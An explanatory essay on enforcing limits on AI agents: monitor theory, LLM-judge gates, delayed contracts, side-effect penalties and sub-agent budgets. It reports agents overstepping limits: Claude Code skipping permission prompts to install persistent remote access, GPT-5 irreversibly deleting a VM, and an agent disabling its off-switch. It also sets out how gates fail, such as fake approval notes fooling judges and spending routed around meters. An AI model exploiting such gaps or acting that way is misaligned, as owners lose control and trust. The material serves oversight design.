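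A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be recognised at a definite moment in a run and can't be repaired by anything the agent does afterwards. For example, if an agent may spend at most $500 and has already spent $480, it breaks the rule when it makes a $30 payment. The term is narrower than "safety" in "AI safety" and doesn't imply that the rule prevents harm, so "never fix a bug" is also a safety property.

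A liveness property is a rule that the agent can still satisfy whatever has happened so far, such as "release every server eventually." An agent that has kept a server for three years might release it tomorrow, so its owner can never be certain that it has broken the rule.

| Rule | When a violation becomes certain | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never spend over $500 | At the payment that takes the total past $500 | Safety |
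| Release every server eventually | Never | Liveness |
| Release every server within 24 hours | When the agent has held a server for more than 24 hours | Safety |
| Acquire no more than the task needs | Never, from the run alone | Comparison between runs |

### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that check each step of a program just before it happens and can do nothing except stop the program. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

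A monitor has a record only of what the program has already done. It must decide to stop a run after a finite number of steps, and those steps must be enough to show that the run breaks the rule. No finite number of steps can show this for a liveness property, such as the rule that an agent must eventually release a server. An agent that has held the server for a month might be about to release it when the monitor stops the run, but if the monitor waits, the agent may keep the server forever.

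An owner can get around this by enforcing a stricter rule. "Never rent a server" is a safety property, and an agent that obeys it can't leave a server unreleased, but it also can't rent one to run a website. Schneider points out that stricter rules in general also forbid runs that would have been harmless.

Monitors of this kind are easy to combine. If one enforces a spending rule and another enforces a permission rule, an agent that has to pass both monitors will obey both rules.

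### Checks before the run

Static analysis checks a program before it runs and accepts or rejects it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, showed that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. A property is decidable if some procedure gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program in finite time.

Whether a program stops within 100 steps, whatever its input, is decidable. The program can read at most 100 symbols in that time, and there are only finitely many inputs of that length, so a checker can try them all. The halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops, is undecidable.

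The $500 rule is undecidable too. If a final step that spends $501 is added to a program that spends nothing, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original one eventually stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule could therefore solve the halting problem. A plan with no open-ended loops avoids this difficulty, because an upper limit on its spending can be calculated. For other programs, a checker that lets no violation through has to reject some harmless ones, as the eBPF verifier does.

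The monitor can easily enforce the same rule during the run by adding up the payments and blocking any that would take the total past $500. It doesn't need to determine beforehand whether the program will ever attempt such a payment.

Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitoring is strictly more powerful than static analysis, provided the monitor can read the program. Such a monitor can do the static analysis itself as soon as the program loads, and then also watch the run. This conclusion assumes that both have the same information. If the static check reads the full source code and the monitor gets a version with some details removed, each may be able to enforce rules that the other can't.

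An agent's owner is usually in this second position. A plan reviewer has the list of steps and the reasons for them, while a billing system has only amounts. If the plan has a limited number of paths, the reviewer can check that every path that rents a server also releases it. Unlike a stop-only monitor, the reviewer can then establish that the agent will eventually release its servers, as long as it follows the plan to the end.

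### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor two more abilities, which are to hold an action back while telling the program it succeeded and to insert actions of its own. Once the held-back actions form an acceptable sequence, the monitor carries them all out. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

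A monitor must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the rule. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker noted in *Edit Automata* (2003) that a monitor could be sound by ignoring the program and always producing the same permitted list of actions.

A monitor with these powers can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. For example, it can enforce the rule "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit" by holding back all the program's actions until it performs the audit. More generally, it can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which are rules under which an endless run is acceptable if and only if it has infinitely many acceptable stopping points.

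"Release every server eventually" isn't one of them if the agent can hold more than one server. Suppose the agent keeps its website online by always renting a new server before it releases the old one:

rent A, rent B, release A, rent C, release B, rent D, release C, …

The agent eventually releases each server it rents, so it obeys the rule. But from the first rental onwards it always holds at least one server, so a monitor that held back its actions until it had released everything would hold them back forever. If the agent could have only one server at a time, each rental and release would form a complete transaction, and the monitor could enforce the rule.

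Holding actions back is often impractical. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. An agent also can't put a website on a server that the monitor has only pretended to rent.

Adding actions is more useful for an agent's owner. *Edit Automata* gives the example of a program that acquires a resource, may use it once, and must then release it. If the program tries to use the resource twice, a monitor that can only stop the program leaves the resource unreleased. A monitor that can add actions releases the resource and then stops the program. Likewise, an owner who stops an agent should have a way ready to release its servers.

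### Deadlines and the clock

A 24-hour deadline turns the rule about releasing servers into a safety property, because if the servers haven't been released by then, the rule has definitely been broken. But a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider noticed this problem with a rule that nobody should have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

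In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) separated the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A stop-only monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation is completed by an event the monitor can prevent. "Allow no login for three time units after a failure" meets this condition, because the monitor can block the login. "Deliver within three time units of a request" doesn't, because the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

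Passing time can also cause a violation of the 24-hour rule. If the monitor stops the agent one minute before the deadline, the agent can no longer release the server. The owner needs a control that can release servers without the agent's help, much as AWS can pause resources by itself. This control needs its own permission to delete servers, and it must start early enough to finish before the deadline. If a deletion can take ten minutes, it must begin within 23 hours and 50 minutes of the start of the rental.

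*Edit Automata* classifies a similar deadline as a mixture of safety and liveness. The difference comes from how one treats a run that ends early. If an agent crashes after eight hours while still holding a server, Ligatti and colleagues would count the finished run as a violation, even though one more action could have corrected it. For rented servers, it makes more sense to keep counting time after the crash, since the host keeps charging.

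The passage of time alone can break the $500 rule, because rented servers keep adding to the bill after the monitor has blocked every new purchase. The owner needs a control that can shut the servers down, unless the monitor reserves the cost of each rental in advance.

### Gates for AI agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates, which are programs that check each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect. A gate can allow an action, block it or replace it with another. Many of these actions, such as payments and emails, are irreversible.

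Ray's first theorem assumes that the gate always has correct answers to the factual questions its rules depend on. Such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to tell whether the actions so far are acceptable. The memory consists of a finite set of states, a few stored values and some counters. The gate updates it after each action and refuses any action that would break the rule.

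A transparent gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. If it isn't one, some endless run breaks the rule even though every beginning of that run could still have led to an acceptable run. The gate has to allow each next action, since the agent may be in the middle of an acceptable run, so it ends up allowing the entire run that breaks the rule. Ray also shows that replacing actions, or making some decisions at random, doesn't remove this limit.

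The paper's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate has to allow a payment because a confirmation may follow, and it can't reverse the payment if none does. The more powerful monitor that Ligatti and colleagues describe could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but it would wait forever if a data seller confirmed only paid orders.

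A spending cap is well within a gate's abilities. Suppose the owner sets a limit of c dollars per recipient per day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient k and day w, and allows a payment of v only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

It then adds v to the counter. With a limit of $50, an agent that has already paid a seller $30 today can pay another $20 but not $25. Each day has a new counter that starts at zero, so the gate never has to reset one. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't change, because an agent that could put tomorrow's date on a payment would get a second allowance.

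Like Stripe's default limit for each provider, this cap doesn't limit total spending. A total limit requires one more counter that includes every payment.

### Checking the rules themselves

An owner with dozens of rules may want to know whether they could ever block an action, since a mistake can leave a rule with no effect. Ray proves that no program can always tell this in advance if the rules may use two counters that can each go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the question is again the halting problem. A gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

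The question is decidable for a narrower class of rules, in which counters never go down and are compared only with fixed numbers. A recipient's counter can depend only on payments to that recipient. Once a counter exceeds every number in the rules, its exact value no longer matters, so there are only finitely many cases to check. Since the rules treat all recipients alike, checking one of them is enough. The number of cases can be very large, but Ray shows that the memory the check needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules.

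Daily spending caps, limits on the number of requests, and a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission all belong to this class. A limit on a stock, such as the number of servers an agent holds at once, is harder to include in the class because the count has to fall when the agent releases something. If the quota is two servers, the count can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the rules can treat these as three separate states. That wouldn't work for a stock with no fixed maximum.

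### "Acquire no more than the task needs"

Suppose a rule says that an agent may use no more resources than its task needs, meaning the smallest amount with which that agent could complete the task. An agent that needs three servers to complete a task obeys the rule when it rents three. A second agent that could complete the same task with two servers breaks the rule if it rents three, although its actions may be identical to the first agent's.

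A record of the run is therefore not enough to determine whether the agent obeyed the rule, because the answer also depends on what the agent could have done instead. Schneider gives rules against information leaks as another example. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider later named rules about whole sets of runs "hyperproperties".

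A plan reviewer can make at least part of the comparison. Given three plans that would do the job, the reviewer can calculate the resources each would use and choose the one that uses the least. But there may be a plan nobody has thought of that would use even less.

An owner can sometimes enforce a rule about how two runs of a program compare without comparing them. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because it would have to work out how the program would have behaved without the file. But an owner can enforce it by altering the program so that its file listings omit the secret file.

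Similarly, an owner may want the agent to buy the same things whether or not it has $168 to spare. The owner can hide the $168 and show the agent a budget of $332. The agent then can't buy something merely because it sees spare money, but it could still waste part of the $332.

The usual substitute for the rule is a cap based on an estimate of what the task needs. A gate can enforce the cap, but a wrong estimate makes the cap too high or too low.

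### When the judge can be wrong

An owner could have a language model judge whether the task needs each purchase, instead of setting a fixed cap. Ray analyses gates that rely on such judges. The judge scores each action, and the gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that there is a best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses for any given information. Combining judges that all use the same information can't improve on that trade-off, but better information can. A reviewer deciding whether the price-comparison agent needs a third server would probably learn more from traffic figures than from a second judge reading the same request.

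Misses also add up over a run. If the gate misses a share β of violations, and the agent attempts H of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

provided the misses are independent. A gate that misses only 1% of violations has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through.

Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions from an existing security test, of which 35 were attacks. With the threshold set to limit missed attacks to 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small older model, missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a 5% target, the method blocked all the instructions whichever model judged them, because 35 attacks were too few to justify a looser threshold. The instructions lacked the context that a real gate would have, so a good judge should do better in practice.

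The judges were easy to mislead. When Ray added a short false note saying that an administrator had approved the action, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in this test.

Ray also tested gates with a small agent in 949 simulated episodes. These were the results:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
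| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient gate's effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the way blocking changes what the agent does next. An agent that can't rent a third server may give up, or it may look for another host. An owner can't tell which it will do from records of how it behaves without a gate, and so has to test it with the gate in place.

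### What the theorems assume

Above all, the theorems about monitors assume that every relevant action passes through the check, a property security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones. The $500 rule likewise has to cover every way the agent can spend money, including through any cloud key that bypasses the gate.

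The check also has to come before the action. A cap based on billing data acts afterwards, so it can guarantee only the looser limit for late caps, C + r × D + W.

The agent must not be able to alter the monitor, its counters or its clock, and the monitor must be able to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor will detect the violation, but by then both programs have access. An owner who wants to reuse a server that an agent says it no longer needs should therefore revoke the agent's key first.

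The results about static analysis assume that the checker has a program, which specifies exactly what the computer will do with each input. An agent's plan is rarely that exact, because it leaves details such as the choice of host to a language model. To get the full guarantee, a checker would have to analyse the model as well as the plan. Even if a reviewer confirms that every path in the plan releases its servers, the agent can still leave a server running unless something makes it follow one of those paths.

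## Acquisition that falls due after the run

A server that an agent forgets to release costs money every hour, so it eventually shows up on a bill. A contract can be harder to notice because it may cost very little during the run and a lot afterwards. Contracts, scheduled jobs, leftover keys and options on future purchases can all lead to the acquisition of resources after the run, and often most of the cost comes then too.

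### A 36-month contract at $90 a month

Suppose the price-comparison agent wants a database for its price history. The host charges $130 a month for one, or $90 a month to customers who sign for 36 months, with nothing to pay upfront. The agent signs. The first month's bill rises from $332 to $422, which is still under the $500 cap, but the owner has now agreed to pay

36 × $90 = $3,240

The contract saves money only if the service needs the database for at least 25 months. The agent's plan covers 12 months, and renting by the month for that long would cost $1,560. An agent that compares only monthly prices will choose the contract anyway.

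| Period | Meter reading | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| First month | $422 | $500 |
| Each later month of the year | $410 | $500 |
| Whole year | $4,932 | $6,000 |

A monthly cap resets each month, so it counts only one instalment at a time. Even a yearly cap would count only 12 of the 36. If the owner closes the site after a year, the remaining $2,160 will pay for a database that nobody uses.

AWS sells similar contracts. The customer commits to a set amount of computing per hour for one or three years and gets a discount of up to 72% (AWS, *What are Savings Plans?*). One payment option requires no money upfront and spreads the commitment over monthly bills (AWS, *What should I consider before purchasing a Savings Plan?*). Over three years, the agent's $3,240 would be a commitment of about 12 cents an hour.

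AWS customers can't modify or cancel these plans, but they can schedule a purchase for a later date. An agent working in March could therefore arrange a three-year commitment that starts on 1 April, and the March meter would record nothing.

### What the reviewer sees and what the meter reads

Options and stakes have the same gap between a small step now and a larger result later. An option is a right to buy something later at an agreed price, and a stake is a share in a business or its future income.

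| Step | What a reviewer may see in the plan | What the meter reads during the run | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a 36-month contract | "Database, $90 a month" | $90 a month | The instalments continue |
| Schedule an hourly price check | "Refresh prices hourly" | The cost of the checks so far | The job runs until somebody deletes it |
| Rent a server for a busy week | "Third server, $60" | The rent so far | The rent continues |
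| Create a key for the data seller | "Access to price data" | $0 | The key works until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| Buy an option on ten servers | "Price guarantee, $5" | $5 | The agent can rent ten servers at a discount |
| Accept 2% of a shop's sales from next year | "Add the shop's link" | $0 | The agent receives income |

The stake is the hardest of these to meter because a spending cap tracks what the agent spends, and here the agent only receives money. The server and the scheduled job are easier because their costs start immediately and a reviewer can ask which later step ends them.

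Review catches the database contract if the plan gives its length. The reviewer multiplies $90 by 36, as with the one-year server contract, and asks why a 12-month service needs a 36-month database. But the plan may say only "find a database for under $100 a month", leaving the agent to choose one during the run. The reviewer approves this sensible limit, the agent signs a contract that meets it, and the metered spending stays under the cap. Both controls work as designed, but the owner still owes $3,240. The reviewer could have prevented this by also requiring a contract that the owner can cancel with a month's notice.

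Charges that depend on later events cause a similar problem. The contract might renew for another 36 months unless the owner objects in time, which would double the commitment to $6,480. Or the host might provide the database free until the site has 100,000 visitors a month, then charge for it. If the plan states such a condition, the reviewer can treat it as a branch and count the most expensive outcome. But the agent may first see the condition in the terms when it signs up, which is too late for the reviewer to count it. The meter would also show no charge for the database until the site reached 100,000 visitors a month.

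### Processes and access that agents have left behind

Some of the documented cases are minor. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes tests in which 16 agents ran scientific simulations. In one run, two agents' processes stayed alive for about 16 and 24 minutes after the agents replied, because a command was waiting for input that would never come. Anyone who treated the reply as the end of the run would have stopped measuring too early. The developers fixed the fault.

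In the trials behind *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), some models also created unnecessary files and folders on the computer hosting the tests. The researchers attribute much of the trouble to tools that gave the models almost unrestricted access.

In a more serious case, the changes were meant to outlast the session. Elastic, a security company, investigated a developer's Mac that was running Claude Code in July 2026. Claude Code, using a setting that skips permission requests, had made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. It had also installed start-up jobs to keep the program and its connection running after a logout or restart. One job checked every minute that the connection still worked.

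Elastic could not determine whether this was an intrusion or a developer using an agent to reach a private dashboard remotely. If the developer asked for permanent access, the agent was following instructions. The case is better evidence that an ordinary coding session can create lasting access than it is that agents seek such access.

People leave cloud resources running too. IT Brew's *How to find and stop cloud-bill 'creep'* quotes the head of a cloud-cost company on "zombie infrastructure", meaning unused resources that nobody has switched off. None of these sources measures how often agents do the same, so they don't show whether agents do it more often than people.

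### Commitment control in public finance

Suppose the owner notices the database contract in the second month and lowers the spending cap to $320. The cap blocks the $90 instalment, but the host has already supplied the database, so the owner still owes the money and gets a bill.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The International Monetary Fund's *Guidelines for Public Expenditure Management* defines arrears as bills for delivered goods or services that remain unpaid after a grace period, normally 30 to 60 days. An official who has reached a monthly cash limit may put a bill in a drawer, so recorded spending stays within the limit while the government's debts grow.

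Whether accounts reveal the problem depends on what they record. These are the amounts they would show for the database contract after one month:

| Method | What it records | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash accounting | Payments made | $90, or $0 if the bill is unpaid |
| Accrual accounting | Goods and services received, whether or not anyone has paid | $90 |
| Commitment recording | Contracts signed | $3,240 |

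Companies use accrual accounting partly because it records unpaid bills. But as Rao points out in *Commitment Control* (2019), it records a liability only once the supplier has delivered something, so it leaves out the 35 months of database service to come.

Commitment control sets the limit at signing. According to a guidance summary from the IMF (2007), its main aim is to manage new obligations rather than the payments that follow. Under this guidance, officials should make commitments only within approved limits and pay only against approved commitments. They should review outstanding commitments and unpaid bills regularly, preferably every month. They should also prevent arrears and clear any that arise as a priority.

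Encumbrance accounting does the arithmetic. When an official approves a purchase, the system sets the money aside, or encumbers it, so that nobody can spend it on anything else. PEMPAL, a network of public finance officials, places this step at the purchase order, before delivery. The amount still available is

budget − payments made − encumbrances

When the government pays part of the bill, the encumbrance falls by the amount of the payment, so the money doesn't count twice.

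The price-comparison agent's owner has allowed $6,000 for the year, and the approved plan needs $3,852 of it, which leaves $2,148. The database contract would commit $3,240, so the system blocks it before the agent signs. A gateway applies the same rule when it reserves money for a model call, but the contract's reservation would last three years.

Whether the contract passes depends on how far ahead the system counts instalments. If it sets aside money only for the 12 instalments of $90 due this year, the contract takes up $1,080 and passes. The owner needs to compare the full commitment with money that will definitely be available, or set a separate limit for later years.

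### How commitment control fails

Even governments with rules of this kind often end up with arrears. Pattanayak and Saxena (2016) report that more than two-thirds of the low- and middle-income countries in one set of assessments had weak expenditure control, and that weak control was associated with higher arrears. This doesn't prove that better control would have prevented the arrears, because a shortage of cash may contribute to both weak control and arrears.

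One common failure is incomplete coverage. Under PEFA's *Dimension 25.2. Effectiveness of expenditure commitment controls*, part of a scoring system for public finance, assessors check whether the controls cover different kinds of spending, including indefinite contracts such as rent and utilities. These contracts have no total to set aside, and neither do the agent's month-to-month servers, though the owner could at least set aside the rent for the notice period.

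Budget periods can also be too short. According to the IMF's *Potential escalation of arrears* (2020), officials may fail to record commitments promptly when the government releases money for only a short period at a time. A monthly allowance of $500 for an agent has this weakness, because it doesn't give the owner a longer-term figure to compare with the cost of a 36-month contract.

Record-keeping is another problem. The *Guidelines* describe spending agencies that are supposed to enter commitments in ledgers called vote books, but do so unreliably or not at all. The problem persists in Pakistan, where officials handle several stages of spending by hand, outside the accounting system, according to an IMF finding reported in Dawn's *IMF slams fiscal mismanagement* (2025). An agent's purchases are at least already digital, so a program could record them automatically.

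Strict controls can also encourage people to bypass them. The *Guidelines* describe governments that added so many checks that officials began to use "exceptional procedures" for urgent spending. Some officials ordered supplies without a formal commitment, and the bills appeared only later. An owner whose system takes a day to approve a $12 domain name will probably start making exceptions too.

### Side-effect penalties and their baselines

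A commitment ledger works only if somebody recognises the commitment. Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a more general method, which penalises an agent for changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the agent a reward at each step of

r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how much that distance matters.

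Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. It would miss most accumulation, since an agent with more servers can usually reach more states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which counts gains as well as losses. They take a set of other goals and measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one:

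penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal i afterwards. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses in the penalty because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not include that gain.

Whether either measure counts a delayed effect depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

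- The starting state is the world as it was before the agent acted. The database contract counts for as long as it lasts, but so do changes that other people make. In one of their test worlds, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The contract still counts, and other people's changes don't. But an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt may then put it back, because in the baseline the vase breaks.
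- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action counts once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

The third baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. When the vase later falls off and breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so there is no difference to penalise. Similarly, the agent pays nothing when it signs the database contract, and the instalment is due in the second month whatever the agent does then.

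The usual correction is an inaction rollout, which simulates the future twice, once with the action and once without it, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. For the database contract, a rollout would find these differences:

| Months ahead | Difference in total payments |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 9 | $810 |
| 36 | $3,240 |

The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked ahead only to step 9 of a run. Krakovna and colleagues object that comparing the two futures at a single later step misses anything that happens afterward. They instead add up the differences at all future steps, giving later steps less weight.

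Turner and colleagues showed how much a short horizon can matter. In one of their tests, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The simplest version of their method, which compares only one step ahead, disabled the switch. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately appears to change little. In their worked illustration, the penalty is 1, but comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Their experiments used γ = 0.996, which would make the penalty 250.

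Looking further ahead doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop, where wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline started at the beginning of the run.

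The same would be true of a database contract with a 14-day right to cancel. An agent that has already been penalized for signing would gain nothing by cancelling on day 10, but it would gain something if the penalty were measured against a baseline from the start of the run.

But this brings back the incentive to undo useful work. An agent rewarded once for launching a website might take the site down afterwards to get closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every moment the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. They argue from their door example but did not test it. They tested their method only in small grid worlds with other side effects. They also assume that somebody has specified what "doing nothing" means, which is hard to do for a business with changing prices and customers.

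More recent work applies the idea to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers, such as smaller models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. The system subtracts a penalty based on the differences between the scores. After each action it adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty:

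new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome was. The target is the average loss the owner will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system therefore becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a good one. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

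That guarantee covers only the losses the system records. If the owner counts the database contract as a loss only when an unneeded instalment arrives in the second year, the loss at signing is zero and the system becomes slightly less cautious. The overseers could still object at signing, but they would have to notice the contract's length, just as a plan reviewer would.

### Ledgers, expiry and end-of-run inventories

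An owner can deal with most of these cases without simulating the future. The owner can use a commitment ledger to record obligations when the agent makes them, set whatever the agent creates to expire unless somebody renews it, and take an inventory of what remains at the end of the run.

| Left by the agent | Commitment ledger | Expiry by default | End-of-run inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month contract | Blocks it before signing | Can't end it | Finds it, perhaps too late to cancel |
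| Hourly price check | Records its future cost | Ends it | Finds it |
| Third server | Records its future rent | Ends it | Finds it |
| Data seller's key | Has no amount to record | Ends it | Finds it if the seller lists its keys |
| Option or stake | Records only the fee, if any | Can't end the agreement | Finds it if somebody reads the agreements |

Of the three, only the ledger can stop the database contract in time. Each entry should include the full cost, the end date, the notice period and any condition that could raise the price. A ledger designed for governments would still leave out most of the server option's value, because it records only what the owner owes. The option obliges the owner to pay only $5 but gives the agent the right to ten cheap servers. The owner would need a second column for rights and future income.

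Each contract also has to be entered in the ledger before it is signed. If the agent can accept a host's terms on a website by itself, the contract is entered afterwards or not at all. It is safer for the agent to request contracts and for a separate program to sign them once the ledger shows enough money for the full term. This will block some good deals. If the service needs a database for three years, signing would save the owner $1,440, but the owner will have to approve an exception.

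Expiry works best for things the owner's own systems control. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* describes a feature that repeats jobs at fixed intervals. At launch, these jobs ran only while Claude Code was active and were automatically deleted after three days. A job that ran every minute could run at most 4,320 times. At one cent per run, that would cost $43.20, compared with $432 over 30 days without expiry.

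But Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks in the cloud that continue independently of any session, which is useful for work that has to run while the user's computer is off. An owner who relies on expiry would have to withhold that option from the agent or give those tasks an end date too.

Expiry can also cause damage. If the price-comparison site's two main servers expire on a Sunday, the site goes down until somebody renews them. If renewals are frequent, people may start approving them without much thought, as Claude Code's users do with most permission requests. Short expiry periods therefore suit test servers and temporary keys better than anything customers depend on.

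An inventory compares what exists at the end of the run with what existed at the start. It should leave out changes other people made and items the plan says to keep, and everything else needs an explanation. The inventory should come from the providers' records, because an agent that has forgotten a server won't report it. It also has to cover more than the cloud account, since the start-up jobs Elastic found were on a laptop.

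AWS lets customers return a Savings Plan of up to $100 an hour within seven days of buying it, but only in the same calendar month. If an agent buys one on 10 April, its owner has about a week to find and return it, but if the agent buys one on 30 April, the owner has only until midnight UTC. An inventory at the end of a long run would often come too late to return the plan, so the owner should check for new contracts every day.

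Somebody also has to act on the list. IT Brew quotes a consultant who recommends linking each cloud cost to a part of the business and having someone there who can explain changes. Letting the agent clean up alone is risky. In the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. An owner could pause an unexplained server for a few days before deleting it, and revoke unexplained keys immediately, since a new key is easy to issue.

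An inventory on 31 March would show the free database as costing nothing, although the host will charge for it once the site has enough visitors. The inventory might also omit the referral agreement, which pays commission from July, because no money has arrived yet. To track both, the owner can enter the visitor threshold and the July date in the ledger and assign a person to check them after the agent has stopped.

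## Accumulation spread over many agents and many runs

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of its task. The price-comparison agent might have one sub-agent buy data and another manage the servers. If every sub-agent gets a copy of the parent's $500 spending cap, the owner could pay far more than $500 without any agent exceeding its cap. If the parent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, there are 13 agents, which together can spend up to 13 × $500 = $6,500.

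### The conservation rule

The remedy is to let an agent give away only budget that it has. If a parent with budget B keeps b₀ for itself and gives its sub-agents b₁ to bₙ, then

b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Each sub-agent follows the same rule when it delegates. The 13 agents then share $500, and adding a fourteenth doesn't raise the total.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) makes this rule part of a formal seven-part contract for each agent: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its resource limits, its time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the work early. A parent agent writes smaller contracts for its sub-agents. The paper's motivating case is a team of four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days. This cost $47,000, about $178 an hour. The engineers had set no budget, so a shared limit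 of almost any size would have helped.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer shared at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The three agents' budgets never added up to more than the parent's. This is a modest result, because the program only had to add three numbers before assigning the budgets.

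Agents can use more than their budgets. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor checks between actions, and the provider reports a call's full token count only when the call ends, so a single long call can go well past the limit. If the other two agents had used their combined budget of 60,000 tokens, the total would have been 116,000, which is 16,000 over the parent's budget. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the parent's budget for surprises, slightly less than this overrun.

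With n agents, the overshoots add up. If Wᵢ is the most by which agent i's last action can exceed its budget, then

total use ≤ B + W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

An overshoot of $5 is trivial for one agent, but for forty agents it comes to $200.

Tight budgets may also reduce performance. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 problems. Pairs with a token budget and at most three rounds used 90% fewer tokens than pairs with no budget and up to six rounds, but solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. With only 70 problems, the experiment can't show whether that gap is a real loss or chance.

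### Spending the same money twice

A parent agent can nominally follow the conservation rule and still lose track of spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, all from public bug reports about 21 open-source projects. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Khan found the cases by searching for words such as "budget" and "runaway", so the collection shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are.

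Khan adds 47 related entries, mostly requests for budget features or admissions by developers that those features are missing. Of all 110 entries, 27 involve retry loops and 11 involve delegation. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with Khan's grouping.

Timing often causes the failures in the delegation cases. Two sub-agents check a shared budget at the same moment and each spends what is left, much as a gateway can let through too many calls that arrive together. Khan reproduced this error in a small program, which overspent in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions never overspent, including one that used a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time read and change the balance.

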